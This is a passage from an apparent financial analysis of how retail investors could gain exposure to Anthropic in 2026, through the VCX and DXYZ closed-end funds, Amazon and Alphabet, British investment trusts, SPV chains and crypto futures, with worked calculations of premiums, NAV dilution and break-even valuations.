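Such sales benefit existing holders at the expense of new ones. If the fund had sold the full $1 billion at $35 a share and paid a 3% commission, it would have issued 28.6 million shares and received $970 million. That would have raised NAV from $21.70 to about $27.10, so new buyers would have paid $35 for about $27.10 of assets. Financial Samurai puts the resulting NAV at $28.50, which seems too high.

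Like an ETF's creation process, the offering limits how long a large premium can last. But Fundrise decides whether to use it, and the profit stays in the fund, whereas an ETF's trading firms would compete it away. The offering also works only against a premium. When the price falls below NAV, the fund has to stop selling shares, and nothing obliges it to buy them back.

### How far Anthropic had to rise

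A buyer who pays a premium needs the portfolio to grow into the price. Let N be the fund's NAV, p the premium, w Anthropic's share of net assets and g the percentage by which Anthropic's shares rise. The buyer pays N(1 + p). If the other holdings stay flat, NAV becomes N(1 + wg), and if the premium has disappeared by then, that is also the market price. The buyer breaks even when

N(1 + wg) = N(1 + p)

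which simplifies to

g = p / w

In the earlier example, with a premium of 100% and a weight of 20%, Anthropic's value would have to rise 500%, from $965 billion to $5.8 trillion, for that stake alone to make up the premium. The weight matters as much as the premium because the buyer overpays on the whole fund, so a smaller stake has to rise more to make up the difference.

The next table uses the 30 June weight of 22.35% and the $965 billion valuation at which the fund carried Anthropic. The last column leaves out dilution from any new shares Anthropic might issue, so it slightly understates the valuation needed.

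| Purchase in 2026 | Premium | Rise needed in Anthropic | Valuation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July, $77.56 | 257% | 1,152% | $12.1 trillion |
| 12 August, $31.89 | 47% | 210% | $3.0 trillion |
| 14 August, $28.71 | 32% | 145% | $2.4 trillion |
| 17 August, $41.00 | 89% | 398% | $4.8 trillion |

Even somebody who bought at the lowest price, on 14 August, needed Anthropic to be worth more than the $2 trillion its backers were predicting. If the fund had kept the third of its stake that it disposed of in the spring, the 12 August buyer would have needed a valuation of about $2.2 trillion, close to the forecasts in the press, instead of $3.0 trillion. Buyers couldn't have known about the disposal, because the filing that revealed it came out two weeks later.

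The calculation is also generous, since it assumes that the price stops falling when it reaches NAV. If the fund ends up at a discount d, the required rise becomes

g = ((1 + p) / (1 − d) − 1) / w

An ordinary closed-end fund discount of 10% raises the 12 August buyer's target to $3.7 trillion. At the 34% discount of 20 November, the target was about $6.3 trillion. That day, according to Financial Samurai, people could buy Anthropic's own shares at a valuation of about $1.6 trillion.

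### The case for holding VCX

Financial Samurai made the most detailed case for the fund in August. It argued that VCX had a far bigger Anthropic stake relative to its size than Amazon did, spread the risk across other private companies, and was open to anyone with a brokerage account. It also warned against paying too much.

On 12 August, a dollar spent on VCX bought 15 cents of Anthropic and 53 cents of other assets, and the remaining 32 cents went to the premium. By 17 August, the Anthropic portion had fallen to 12 cents and the premium had grown to 47 cents. A dollar spent on AGIX in late August bought 1.9 cents of Anthropic, with almost no premium. VCX was a better choice than AGIX for someone who wanted the most Anthropic exposure per dollar and was willing to spend a large part of the money on the premium, about a third on 12 August.

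But holders overestimated how much they owned. The blog calculated that each VCX share had come to contain about $10.11 of Anthropic, while the figure in the June filing was $4.85. The blogger had applied the 20.7% weight to the whole NAV, including cash and bonds, and couldn't have known that a third of the position was gone. Most August buyers probably didn't have a good idea of what they were getting either, since even an enthusiast who builds spreadsheets of the fund's filings was wrong by a factor of two.

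Diversification helped buyers who paid $31.89 a share, but not nearly enough for them to break even. Databricks raised money in August at $190 billion, up from $134 billion, and OpenAI closed a round in October at a valuation about 50% higher than its last. Given their weights in the fund, those two gains add about $2.10 to NAV. Valuing Anthropic at $1.6 trillion adds about $3.20 more, bringing NAV to roughly $27 before fees. A buyer at $31.89 would still have been down 15% if the shares had traded at NAV. To break even with Anthropic at $1.6 trillion, the rest of the portfolio had to rise by about 41%, and a good part of it was cash and bonds, which couldn't rise much.

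Investors could buy VCX without being accredited, but the same was true of AGIX, which traded close to NAV. Open access was a much stronger argument for VCX before March, because Fundrise's customers could still buy the same portfolio without a premium.

Those earlier customers did far better than the people who bought from them. Someone who had paid $18.97 just before the listing could sell at $31.89 or more in the days after the lock-up ended, a gain of at least 68%. Those who held on until 20 November had lost 25%. Readers commenting on the blog were angry about this, and one complained that Fundrise hadn't let them cash out when the price was above $300. They could not all have done so, because the price was that high partly because they weren't allowed to sell.

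Investors who bought at the close on 12 August lost 55%, and those who bought on the 17th lost 65%. The first group lost $17.59 a share, of which $10.19 came from the premium disappearing and $7.40 from the shares then falling below NAV. None of the loss came from a fall in the last reported NAV, and Anthropic's value had risen.

### The fall before Anthropic began trading

On the morning of 19 November, before Anthropic's first trade, VCX was down 8.6% and DXYZ 4.8%, according to EconoTimes' *Fundrise Innovation Fund Falls 8.6% Before Anthropic Trading* (2026). The timing suggests that VCX fell because it had been one of a few ways for ordinary investors to own Anthropic, and within hours they would be able to buy the shares themselves.

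Financial Samurai attributed VCX's fall partly to holders selling it to buy ANT, and several readers agreed. It also blamed general gloom about technology shares, but that doesn't fit that morning very well, because Nvidia and Micron both rose in early trading. There had also been no bad news about Anthropic, which had just priced its offering above its initial range.

The 8.6% fall was part of a much larger decline. A reader put the price at over $23 on 11 November, slightly above the June NAV, and nine days later it was $14.30, a fall of nearly 40%. Some holders may have sold during that period to raise cash for their IPO orders. That would explain selling before the offering priced on the 18th better than selling on the 19th, unless people who had received few shares were selling to buy more on the open market. The blog's author, for example, got only 4.6% of what he had asked for.

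Direct access to Anthropic stock can explain why VCX's premium disappeared, but it doesn't explain a 34% discount well, because the fund still owns its portfolio. On the June figures, VCX's assets other than Anthropic came to $16.85 a share, more than the fund's $14.30 share price. The market was pricing the fund as if its Anthropic stake were worth nothing and its other assets were overvalued. Financial Samurai interprets the price as valuing Anthropic at about $623 billion, but that assumes the discount applies equally to every holding, and we can't tell from the price which holdings investors were discounting.

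Investors had reasons to mark down the whole fund. Its NAV was almost five months old, much of the portfolio was held in vehicles that outsiders couldn't identify, and the management fee would continue however the shares performed. Many owners had also bought the fund for a quick gain from the IPO and had no reason to stay when the gain didn't come. The switch into ANT may plausibly explain part of the fall, but no data exist on who sold.

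Fundrise could narrow the discount by buying back shares. If it bought a tenth of them at $14.30, NAV for the remaining holders would rise from $21.70 to about $22.50, but the fund would have to use its cash or sell private holdings to pay for them. On 20 November, the blogger behind Financial Samurai bought more shares and was hoping for a buyback.

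## DXYZ: a fund bought for Anthropic that held mostly other companies

At the end of August 2026, a dollar spent on DXYZ bought about 24 cents of Anthropic stock and about 46 cents of cash. That was more Anthropic stock than a dollar bought through VCX or AGIX. Buyers couldn't have worked out these figures at the time, because both figures depend on accounts for the end of September. Someone who paid $33.19 a share on 31 August had lost 27% by 27 November.

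### A third of the way to 100 companies

Destiny Tech100 aims to own shares in 100 late-stage private technology companies, buying them in funding rounds and from existing holders, according to FinancialReports' *Destiny Tech100 Inc*. The fund dates from 2020 and listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 26 March 2024, two years before VCX. Destiny Tech100 charges an annual management fee of 2.5% of assets, compared with 1.85% at VCX and 0.99% at AGIX.

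At the end of 2025 the fund held 31 companies, some in tiny amounts, but not Anthropic. Destiny Tech100's *Supplement No. 3* (2026), an update to its prospectus, puts the portfolio at $434.0 million, including $205.3 million in cash or a money market fund. SpaceX was the largest company at 16.3%, followed by the military drone developer Shield AI (4.1%) and Databricks (4.0%). OpenAI made up 2.1%, less than Beast Industries, the YouTuber MrBeast's company (3.5%). Sri's figure for SpaceX, reported in May 2026, was 16.2%. It was probably nearly five months old, since it almost matches the year-end weight.

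Nearly half of the portfolio was cash in a money market fund yielding 3.68%. After the 2.5% management fee, investors earned a little over 1% on that cash.

### The spike of April 2024

DXYZ traded at an extreme premium long before VCX existed. Its NAV was $5.07 a share at the end of March 2024, days after it listed. In early April the shares briefly traded above $100, about 20 times NAV, then lost most of that gain within weeks.

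The portfolio does not explain the spike. Destiny Tech100 reported a NAV of $5.15 a share at the end of June 2024, up 8 cents from March, and a portfolio worth $56.4 million. That implies about 11 million shares, so at $100 a share the market valued the fund at about $1.1 billion. The fund has since warned in its prospectus, reproduced in Benzinga's *Destiny Tech100 Launches Up To $1 Billion At-The-market Common Stock Offering* (2026), that no material change in its finances or results explained the swings in its share price since the listing.

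A buyer at $100 had lost about three-quarters of the money by late November 2026, even though NAV had risen more than sevenfold.

The premium shrank after the spike but lasted. Lee, Shleifer and Thaler found that the typical closed-end fund traded at a discount within 120 trading days of its launch. DXYZ still traded at a premium after two years, and that premium averaged 235% over the year to 29 May 2026, according to CEF Connect's *Destiny Tech100 Inc* page. The premium probably lasted because small investors still had few other ways to buy SpaceX or OpenAI.

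### Selling new shares above NAV

A lasting premium lets a closed-end fund raise money on very good terms. DXYZ has an arrangement with the investment bank Jefferies to sell new shares on the exchange at the market price, as VCX arranged to do in September 2026. If the fund has n shares with a NAV of N, and sells m new ones for P each after commission, NAV becomes

(nN + mP) / (n + m)

This is higher than N whenever P is higher than N. The new buyers supply the difference.

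On 30 September 2025, Destiny Tech100 had a portfolio of $153.3 million and a NAV of $11.37 per share, which implies about 13.5 million shares. By the end of December it had sold 8,121,853 new shares for $244.6 million after costs, or $30.11 each, 165% above the September NAV. If the value of the existing portfolio had stayed the same, these sales would have raised the NAV to $18.42 per share, with $397.9 million spread across 21.6 million shares.

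| Per share | Before the sales | After the sales | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing holder's assets | $11.37 | $18.42 | +$7.05 |
| New buyer's money, then assets | $30.11 | $18.42 | −$11.69 |

About $95 million passed from the new buyers to the existing holders. The new buyers may not have noticed, because the market price of their shares didn't have to fall.

The actual NAV at the end of December was $19.97, which Destiny Tech100 (2026) reported as a 76% rise in three months. By the calculation above, $7.05 of the $8.60 increase, or about four-fifths, came from share sales rather than investment gains. The split is approximate because the fund sold the shares gradually while the value of its holdings was changing.

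The sales also reduce the premium, both by adding to the supply of shares and by raising NAV. At a price of $30.11, a rise in NAV from $11.37 to $18.42 cuts the premium from 165% to 63%.

The manager also benefits, because its 2.5% annual fee on another $244.6 million in assets comes to about $6.1 million a year, whether or not the fund has invested the money.

### The $100 million Anthropic purchase

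The share sales left the fund with plenty of cash, and on 26 January 2026 it put $100 million into an SPV called Magnitude ANC III, LLC. The fund doesn't own Anthropic shares itself, but its February filing describes the investment as "economic exposure to" Anthropic's Series B preferred shares, which the company issued in an early funding round.

That wording probably means there was at least one more SPV in between. In the same filing, the fund generally writes "invested in" for an SPV that owns a company's shares and "economic exposure to" for one that reaches them through other SPVs. Its larger SpaceX holding, for example, went through five SPVs that had further SPVs beneath them. The filing doesn't indicate whether Anthropic's board had approved the transfer of the shares. Anthropic would treat an unapproved transfer as void.

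The fund disclosed the purchase on 11 February. The next morning its shares rose more than 9% before the market opened, to $33.68. Stock News' *Destiny Tech100 Surges Over 9% in Pre-Market Trading* (2026) attributed the rise to the new investments. Based on the year-end share count, it added about $60 million to the fund's market value. Exchanging $100 million of cash for $100 million of Anthropic stock doesn't make a fund richer, so investors were either paying extra for the Anthropic name or expecting the stake to rise in value. Some may also have been reacting to the 76% rise in NAV announced at the same time.

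Press reports that spring described the fund's Anthropic weight as undisclosed. The fund had not published a percentage, but readers could estimate one from its February filing. The purchase equaled 23% of the year-end portfolio, and at cost it was larger than the SpaceX stake, which the fund had valued at about $71 million. Anthropic may already have overtaken SpaceX by May, when Sri's article named SpaceX as the largest holding.

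### From the May peak to the end of June

The table shows the price from the summer of 2025 onward, with the closest available NAV and its date. The figure for 31 August is the price one of the fund's officers paid.

| Date | Price | NAV | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | $34.14 | $6.92 (June 2025) | 393% |
| 12 February 2026, before the open | $33.68 | $19.97 (December 2025) | 69% |
| 21 May 2026 | $61.66 | $24.56 (March 2026) | 151% |
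| 29 May 2026 | $52.50 | $24.56 (March 2026) | 114% |
| 5 June 2026 | $41.79 | $24.56 (March 2026) | 70% |
| 30 June 2026 | $25.76 | $24.56 (March 2026) | 5% |
| 31 August 2026 | $33.19 | $38.32 (September 2026) | −13% |
| 25 September 2026 | $30.62 | $38.32 (September 2026) | −20% |
| 19 November 2026, before the open | $24.26 | $38.32 (September 2026) | −37% |
| 27 November 2026 | $24.24 | $38.32 (September 2026) | −37% |

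The $61.66 price on 21 May comes from a prospectus for up to $1 billion of new shares, which the fund published within days of the 27% jump that Sri described. The shares went as high as $72.87, probably in the same week or so, then fell quickly. FinancialContent's *Destiny Tech100 Inc. Common Stock (NYSE:DXYZ) Stock Quote* shows a close of $41.79 on 5 June, a week before SpaceX listed.

DXYZ jumped again on the morning of SpaceX's listing, according to news reports collected by MarketBeat, but the rise didn't last. Institutional holdings compiled in *Destiny Tech100 Inc* imply a price of $25.76 at the end of June, down 38% from 5 June. That was barely above the March NAV and probably below the true NAV, because Anthropic's May funding round had made the fund's stake in Anthropic more valuable and any new shares the fund sold in May or early June would have raised NAV further.

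Both SpaceX's listing and the new supply of DXYZ shares could have caused the fall. The fund had about 21.6 million shares at the end of 2025. The market value and price in Google Finance's *Destiny Tech100 Inc* imply about 47.7 million by 25 September. But VCX, which wasn't selling new shares at the time, lost most of its premium in the same weeks. The new DXYZ shares may have sped up the fall, but the premium would probably have shrunk even without them.

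People who bought at $61.66 had lost 61% by 27 November. NAV rose 56% between March and September, partly because investors paid such prices for new shares.

### What an August buyer could have known

By August, some writers were presenting DXYZ mainly as an Anthropic investment. MarketBeat's list of articles includes "DXYZ Is A Great Way To Play Anthropic Pre-IPO", published on 3 July by Seeking Alpha, an investment website.

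For most of August, investors could learn from the fund's filings that it had paid $100 million for its Anthropic stake, that its NAV had been $24.56 on 31 March, and that it had permission to sell up to $1 billion of new shares. They couldn't learn how many of those shares it had sold or how much the stake had gained since the May round. New shares would have lowered Anthropic's weight in the fund and the gain would have raised it, so the 23% estimate from February was about as good as any.

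Until the fund published its June results on 28 August, someone paying around $33 a share appeared to be paying a premium of about 35% over net asset value. Anthropic made up 23% of the fund, so at that premium each dollar bought 17 cents of Anthropic.

The true figure was higher. The fund announced a NAV of $38.32 at the end of September, according to Stock Analysis' *Destiny Tech100 Inc. (DXYZ)*. The best available figures for the weights come from a breakdown that a trader called Gurgavin posted on X on 19 November, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Destiny Tech100 (DXYZ) trading at a 35% discount to NAV* (2026). It lists Anthropic at 21%, OpenAI at 13%, SpaceX at 8%, about 30 other startups at 18%, and cash at 40%. Combining the NAV with these weights gives the following for a dollar spent at $33.19.

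| Asset | Amount per dollar spent |
|---|---|
| Cash | 46 cents |
| Anthropic | 24 cents |
| Other startups | 21 cents |
| OpenAI | 15 cents |
| SpaceX | 9 cents |
| Total | $1.15 |

The 21% weight for Anthropic is plausible, though the weights aren't from a filing. With 47.7 million shares, 21% of NAV is about $384 million, or 3.8 times what the fund paid in January. The value of AGIX's Anthropic stake also rose about 3.8-fold between the end of January and the start of November, so DXYZ could have reached 21% without buying more.

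DXYZ's old accounts made the fund look like a worse deal than it was, unlike VCX's. On 5 September, Insider Monkey still asked in a headline whether the fund was a "premium trap", though it was probably trading at a discount.

The fund's own officers were buying by then. According to Insidervault's *DXYZ insider trading*, its chief executive, Sohail Prasad, bought 56,000 shares at an average of $31.56 between 1 and 3 September 2026, just after the June results came out. He spent $1.8 million, much less than the $14.0 million for which he and a joint filer had sold 409,500 shares in July 2025. The price per share was similar both times, but it was almost five times NAV in July 2025 and below NAV in September 2026. Even so, the shares Prasad bought in September had lost 23% of their value by 27 November.

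### The discount in November

DXYZ fell 4.8% on the morning of 19 November, a little over half as much as VCX. If some holders were selling to buy Anthropic itself, a smaller fall makes sense for DXYZ, which no longer traded at a premium. Most of its decline since August had come before that morning. The price settled once Anthropic was trading, and InsiderPrint's *Destiny Tech100 (DXYZ) Stock Insider Trading* lists a close of $24.24 on 27 November, 2 cents below Gurgavin's purchase price eight days earlier.

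A price of $24.24 is 37% below the September NAV. 24/7 Wall St. pointed out that the discount on the companies is larger than the discount on the whole fund, because so much of the fund is cash, which is worth its stated value. On Gurgavin's weights, the fund holds $15.33 a share in cash, $8.05 in Anthropic and $3.07 in SpaceX, a total of $26.45. Investors could therefore buy the fund for less than the value of its cash and its stakes in those two listed companies, even before counting its stakes in OpenAI and about 30 other startups.

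24/7 Wall St. also cautioned that the discount is only as reliable as the fund's estimates of its private holdings' value. That caution applies less to Anthropic, which now has a market price. Its shares closed at $91.88 on 27 November, above the IPO price, so an inflated value for the Anthropic stake is unlikely to explain much of the discount.

Costs and uncertainty better explain the discount. The annual fee of 2.5% of assets is about 96 cents a share, or 4% of the $24.24 share price, and the SPVs may charge fees too. The fund could also spend its cash on overpriced private shares, and the 40% figure may already be out of date. These factors don't obviously add up to a 37% discount, and some of it may reflect a lack of buyers now that two of the fund's best-known companies trade on Nasdaq.

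Longer-term holders did poorly for the same reason. NAV more than tripled between September 2025 and September 2026, but the share price rose only 7.7% in the 12 months to 27 November. Buyers at the start of those 12 months had paid about twice NAV, and as that premium disappeared, they lost nearly all the benefit of the fund's gains.

Saba Capital, a hedge fund known for buying closed-end funds at a discount and pressing them to return money to shareholders, has built a stake in DXYZ. It bought 208,774 shares at $24.25 on 24 November, bringing its holding to just over 5 million, more than a tenth of the fund. InsiderPrint lists a further $3.9 million purchase in a filing three days later. If the discount closed completely and NAV stayed the same, Saba would make about 58%.

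DXYZ has enough cash to narrow the discount by buying back shares. If it spent $244.6 million, the amount it raised in the last quarter of 2025, it could retire about 10.1 million shares at $24.24 each, 2 million more than it sold to raise that sum. NAV per share would rise from $38.32 to about $42.10. The gain would go to the remaining holders, at the expense of those who sold their shares back for less than NAV.

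## Other routes to Anthropic shares: listed owners, British trusts, private vehicles and crypto tokens

Investors who didn't want AGIX, VCX or DXYZ could buy shares in Amazon or Alphabet, which owned large stakes in Anthropic, or in a British investment trust that held Anthropic shares. Each dollar invested this way bought a few cents of Anthropic. Private vehicles and crypto tokens offered much more concentrated exposure to the company, but Anthropic warned in May 2026 that it would not recognize many of the claims behind them. Crypto futures were not backed by any shares.

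### Amazon and Alphabet

At the time of the IPO, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Alphabet's Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the IPO price of $83, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's 1.77 billion about $147 billion. Google bought about $10 billion of its shares in a private sale alongside the IPO.

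Those values look too low for a company valued at $1.5 trillion, since 14.6% of that would be $219 billion. The percentages seem to count only the roughly 13.3 billion shares that existed at the IPO, which were worth about $1.1 trillion. The $1.5 trillion figure probably also includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to staff with stock options. Multiplying the number of shares by the price avoids the problem.

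Dividing a stake by its owner's market value gives the look-through exposure. At the end of 2025, Amazon was worth roughly $2.5 trillion and Alphabet roughly $3.8 trillion. Both values have changed since, so the table covers a range.

| Owner's market value | Amazon's stake as a share of it | Alphabet's stake as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 trillion | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| $3 trillion | 5.4% | 4.9% |
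| $4 trillion | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| $5 trillion | 3.2% | 2.9% |

Even at a market value of $5 trillion, either company's stock contained more Anthropic per dollar than AGIX, which held 1.9 cents per dollar in August. Amazon would have to be worth about $8.5 trillion for its shares to contain as little. Buyers of either company's stock also paid no fund fee.

Amazon's exposure is larger than the table shows because it also owns notes that can convert into Anthropic shares. It can't convert them while its stake is above 12%. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon would own 3.48 billion shares if it converted them all. Those would be worth about $289 billion at the IPO price, or 11.6% of a $2.5 trillion Amazon. Tax reduces the exposure, because if Amazon sold its current shares at $83, federal tax at 21% would take about $30 billion of the gain.

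August buyers didn't have the prospectus. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon did not disclose its percentage stake in Anthropic, and that estimates based on its filings put the stake in the mid-to-high teens, worth $135 billion to $160 billion at the May valuation. The estimates allowed a rough calculation, but professional investors had them too. Amazon had already booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter. A buyer could expect an extra profit from the stake only if Anthropic did better than the market expected.

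Even a large rise in Anthropic's share price has little effect on Amazon's. The 17% gain on Anthropic's first day of trading added about $27 billion to the value of Amazon's stake, or 1.1% of Amazon's $2.5 trillion market value. An ordinary day's news about Amazon's shops or data centers could easily move its share price more than that.

Anthropic is also a major customer of Amazon and Google. It has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the computing power. If Anthropic got into serious trouble, both companies could lose that business as well as much of the value of their Anthropic shares. But both also sell AI models that compete with Claude. If Anthropic lost customers to Google's Gemini, Alphabet's shareholders would lose on the Anthropic stake and gain on Gemini, which makes Alphabet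 an especially poor substitute for Anthropic stock.

Amazon and Google can't vote their Anthropic shares. They hold Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as the Class A stock sold to the public and generally becomes Class A when the holder sells it to an outsider, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The lack of voting rights therefore shouldn't reduce the price either company could get for its shares.

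### British investment trusts

An investment trust is a British closed-end fund listed on the London Stock Exchange. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* lists five that held Anthropic, with the latest weights available on 2 June. The other columns show how much Anthropic exposure £1 would have bought at a 10% discount to net asset value (NAV) and at a 10% premium.

| Trust | Anthropic's weight | Per pound at a 10% discount | Per pound at a 10% premium |
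|---|---|---|---|
| Baillie Gifford US Growth | 7.5% | 8.3p | 6.8p |
| Schiehallion Fund | 7.3% | 8.1p | 6.6p |
| Scottish Mortgage | 2.6% | 2.9p | 2.4p |
| RIT Capital Partners | 0.2% | 0.2p | 0.2p |
| Pantheon International | 0.1% | 0.1p | 0.1p |

British trusts have often traded at a discount in recent years. Scottish Mortgage announced large share buybacks in 2024 in response to its discount. Late that year Saba Capital, the hedge fund that later bought into DXYZ, began a campaign against seven trusts it considered poor performers, including Baillie Gifford US Growth, and lost the shareholder votes. In August, VCX still traded at a premium, and DXYZ appeared to. British trusts probably differed from these US funds that month, but this is unproven because MoneyWeek gives no discounts or premiums for June, and excitement about SpaceX and Anthropic may have changed them by August.

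Investors would have got more Anthropic exposure per pound from either of the two largest holders than from AGIX, even if those holders had traded at a fairly high premium to NAV. Baillie Gifford US Growth would have had to trade at almost four times NAV to give them as little as AGIX.

The June weights may also be far too low, because published weights usually lag by some weeks and these probably predate the funding round of 28 May. VCX raised its valuation of Anthropic's shares about 2.3-fold after the round. If Baillie Gifford US Growth did the same and its other holdings stayed flat, Anthropic's weight would have risen from 7.5% to about 16%. A pound spent on the trust at NAV would then have bought as much Anthropic stock as the same money spent on VCX on 12 August. The rest of the pound would have bought stakes in other companies, whereas VCX buyers also paid a premium.

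Baillie Gifford, an Edinburgh investment firm, manages the three trusts with the largest weights in Anthropic. Baillie Gifford's *Anthropic* (2025) explains that the firm invested at a valuation of $183 billion, in a deal announced in September 2025. The firm had stayed out until then because it wasn't sure AI models could be a lasting business, and it still considered the risks significant. It defended the price as 20 times the run-rate revenue it expected Anthropic to reach by the end of 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, about 20 times its run rate at the time, so revenue growth accounts for nearly all of the rise in valuation.

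Anthropic's May announcement named Baillie Gifford among the significant investors in the round, so there was little doubt that the company recognized the firm as an investor. This gave the trusts an advantage over any fund that bought through intermediaries. The main risk for the trusts' shareholders was that the rest of the portfolio would do badly.

American retail investors could also buy some unlisted funds, such as the ARK Venture Fund. *My Anthropic Hunch Saved Me on May 11th*, a post by Colby on a trading blog, groups it with DXYZ as a fund that trades at a premium, but investors actually buy ARK's shares from the fund at NAV. They can have trouble selling them, because the fund buys back only a limited number each quarter. Fundrise's customers had a similar arrangement before VCX listed.

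### Special purpose vehicles

Accredited investors could try to invest indirectly in Anthropic through a special purpose vehicle (SPV). Colby, who considered this in February, found that marketplaces for private shares usually required at least $25,000. He also found that buyers often got an interest in an SPV instead of shares, and that the SPV sometimes owned only part of another SPV.

Such a chain starts with an SPV that buys shares from an employee or an early investor. A second SPV buys an interest in the first and sells interests in itself to the public. Investors in the second SPV have a claim on that vehicle but no direct claim on Anthropic. They rely on each manager to have bought what it said it bought and to pass on the proceeds.

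Every manager can charge fees. Suppose an investor puts $25,000 into an outer SPV, which invests through an inner one. Each takes 5% at the start and 20% of its profit at the end. The rates are only an illustration, and many SPVs charge an annual fee too. If the shares double, the money moves as follows:

1. The outer SPV keeps $1,250 and sends $23,750 to the inner one.
2. The inner SPV keeps $1,187.50 and buys $22,562.50 of Anthropic shares.
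3. The shares double to $45,125. The inner SPV keeps $4,512.50, a fifth of its profit, and pays out $40,612.50.
4. The outer SPV keeps $3,372.50, a fifth of its own profit, and pays the investor $37,240.

The investor has made 49% on shares that rose 100%. The shares have to rise about 15% before the investor makes a profit. Some sellers also charge more for the shares than they paid for them, and the investor may never find out.

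#### The notice of 11 May

Uncertain ownership was a bigger problem than fees. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) pointed out that many people, and even institutions, might think they had Anthropic shares when they didn't. On 11 May Anthropic updated its February notice about unapproved transfers, which drew much more attention to it. According to Axios, the updated version named eight trading platforms, including the well-known marketplaces Forge and Hiive.

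In the notice, Anthropic (2026) says that it does not permit SPVs to acquire its stock and that any transfer to one is void. It warns that forward contracts, which promise shares at a later date, and tokenized securities may have no value for the same reason. It advises people to assume that any offer to invest in Anthropic, even indirectly, is invalid. The current version lists only one unauthorized firm, Unicorns Exchange, but Anthropic says that removing a firm from the list doesn't mean it approves of the firm's products.

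A court might not agree with Anthropic in every case. MEXC's *Anthropic declared all unauthorized secondary trades of its stock void* (2026) quotes a crypto lawyer, Gabriel Shapiro, who expected significant litigation under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated. Delaware lets companies restrict transfers of their stock, but a restriction adopted after shares are issued binds only the holders who agreed to it or voted for it.

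It therefore matters whether the restriction was new. Blockport's *Anthropic voids unauthorized secondary trades; Delaware test* reports that Anthropic changed its bylaws on 11 May. That seems to be a misreading, because the notice dates from February and describes restrictions already in the bylaws. If the restriction was in place when the shares were issued, Anthropic has a strong case against anyone who bought them without approval. Its case is weaker against someone who bought an interest in an SPV that was already a legitimate shareholder, because the shares never changed hands. The notice covers "any interest in Anthropic stock", apparently to include such purchases.

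Some SPVs may well be legitimate shareholders. The newsletter OnlyCFO says many apparently bought Anthropic stock from the bankruptcy estate of FTX, the crypto exchange that collapsed in 2022, and criticizes Anthropic for not acknowledging this. It also explains that most other chains of ownership would fail because even a legitimate shareholder needs the board's approval to move shares into an SPV, and one missing approval can undermine every interest sold further down the chain.

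VCX and DXYZ, which both appear to have relied on SPVs, don't seem to have written off their Anthropic stakes after the notice. VCX raised its valuation at the end of June, and DXYZ's NAV growth would be hard to explain if its stake had become worthless. The funds had an interest in high valuations, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic accepted their claims.

There is no reliable count of how many SPV investors ended up with real shares after the November listing. An SPV that Anthropic recognizes now owns stock with a market price, and can sell it or hand it to its investors once any lock-up ends. Investors in a chain of SPVs that Anthropic doesn't recognize can only demand their money back from whoever sold them the interest. Some investors may not yet know which group they are in, because they can't tell whether their manager is waiting for a lock-up to end or has no shares to deliver.

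### Crypto tokens and futures

Two crypto companies, PreStocks and Ventuals, offered round-the-clock trading in Anthropic's value without the $25,000 minimum of a typical SPV. Bloomberg's *AI’s Hottest Private Firms Have Booming Crypto Shadow Market* (2026) described both on 5 May, six days before the notice.

PreStocks sold tokens that it said were backed by interests in SPVs. This added another company to the SPV chain, so token holders had all the problems of SPV investors plus the risk that the token's issuer would fail. The notice affected this market immediately. Colby describes an unnamed Anthropic token, built on SPVs, that fell about 36% in one day, from about $1,400 to $900, though Anthropic's business hadn't changed.

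Ventuals offered perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that let traders bet on a price. A trader deposits collateral and gains or loses money as the price moves. Regular payments between traders betting on a rise and those betting on a fall are supposed to keep the contract near the value it tracks. Anthropic had no public share price, so the contract's price depended mostly on estimates and the traders' own opinions. Nobody involved owned any shares, so there was no share transfer that Anthropic's bylaws could void.

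Futures also carry the risk of leverage, which lets a trader take a position larger than the deposit. With a $1,000 deposit and a $3,000 position, a fall of one third wipes out the whole deposit, and the exchange will usually close the position before that point. A trader who is right about Anthropic's value in November can therefore still lose the deposit if the price falls far enough in July.

The platform can also close, as Ventuals did in mid-June. Coin Insider's *Ventuals Shuts Down OpenAI and Anthropic Markets on Hyperliquid* reports that the platform automatically settled all positions at the average price of the previous 24 hours. The Anthropic contract settled at $1,618.90, equivalent to a valuation of about $1.62 trillion, according to BeInCrypto's *Ventuals Exit Costs Hyperliquid Two High-Profile AI Markets*. Traders who had planned to hold until the IPO had to accept that price.

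Ventuals was no longer operating by August, but its main competitor, TradeXYZ, had about 95% of the trading volume in pre-IPO contracts on Hyperliquid, the crypto exchange that both used. By November, traders had open positions of about $422 million in Anthropic futures on Hyperliquid and Binance, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Contracts Draw About $422 Million in Prelisting Open Interest* (2026). SpaceX contracts had reached $251 million at a similar stage.

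The next table compares the futures prices with the other valuations. The last two rows show the $1.5 trillion IPO valuation scaled by the change in the share price.

| Date in 2026 | Basis | Anthropic's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Funding round | $965 billion |
| Mid-June | Final Ventuals price | $1.62 trillion |
| Just before the listing | Futures on Binance and Hyperliquid | about $1.7 trillion |
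| 18 November | IPO price, $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November | First close, $97.17 | about $1.76 trillion |
| 27 November | Close, $91.88 | about $1.66 trillion |

The futures predicted Anthropic's value fairly well. In June their prices implied a valuation 68% higher than the one professional investors had given the company less than three weeks earlier, and within 3% of its value in late November. Their last prices before the listing were also closer to the first day's close than the IPO price was.

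Because the forecast was accurate, traders who bought at that price had little profit to make. Even if a trader who opened a futures position at $1.62 trillion in June could have kept it until 27 November, they would have roughly broken even before fees and the regular payments to other traders. Professional investors in the May funding round did much better because they bought at $965 billion, a price the futures did not offer retail traders.

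#### Tokens sold for the IPO

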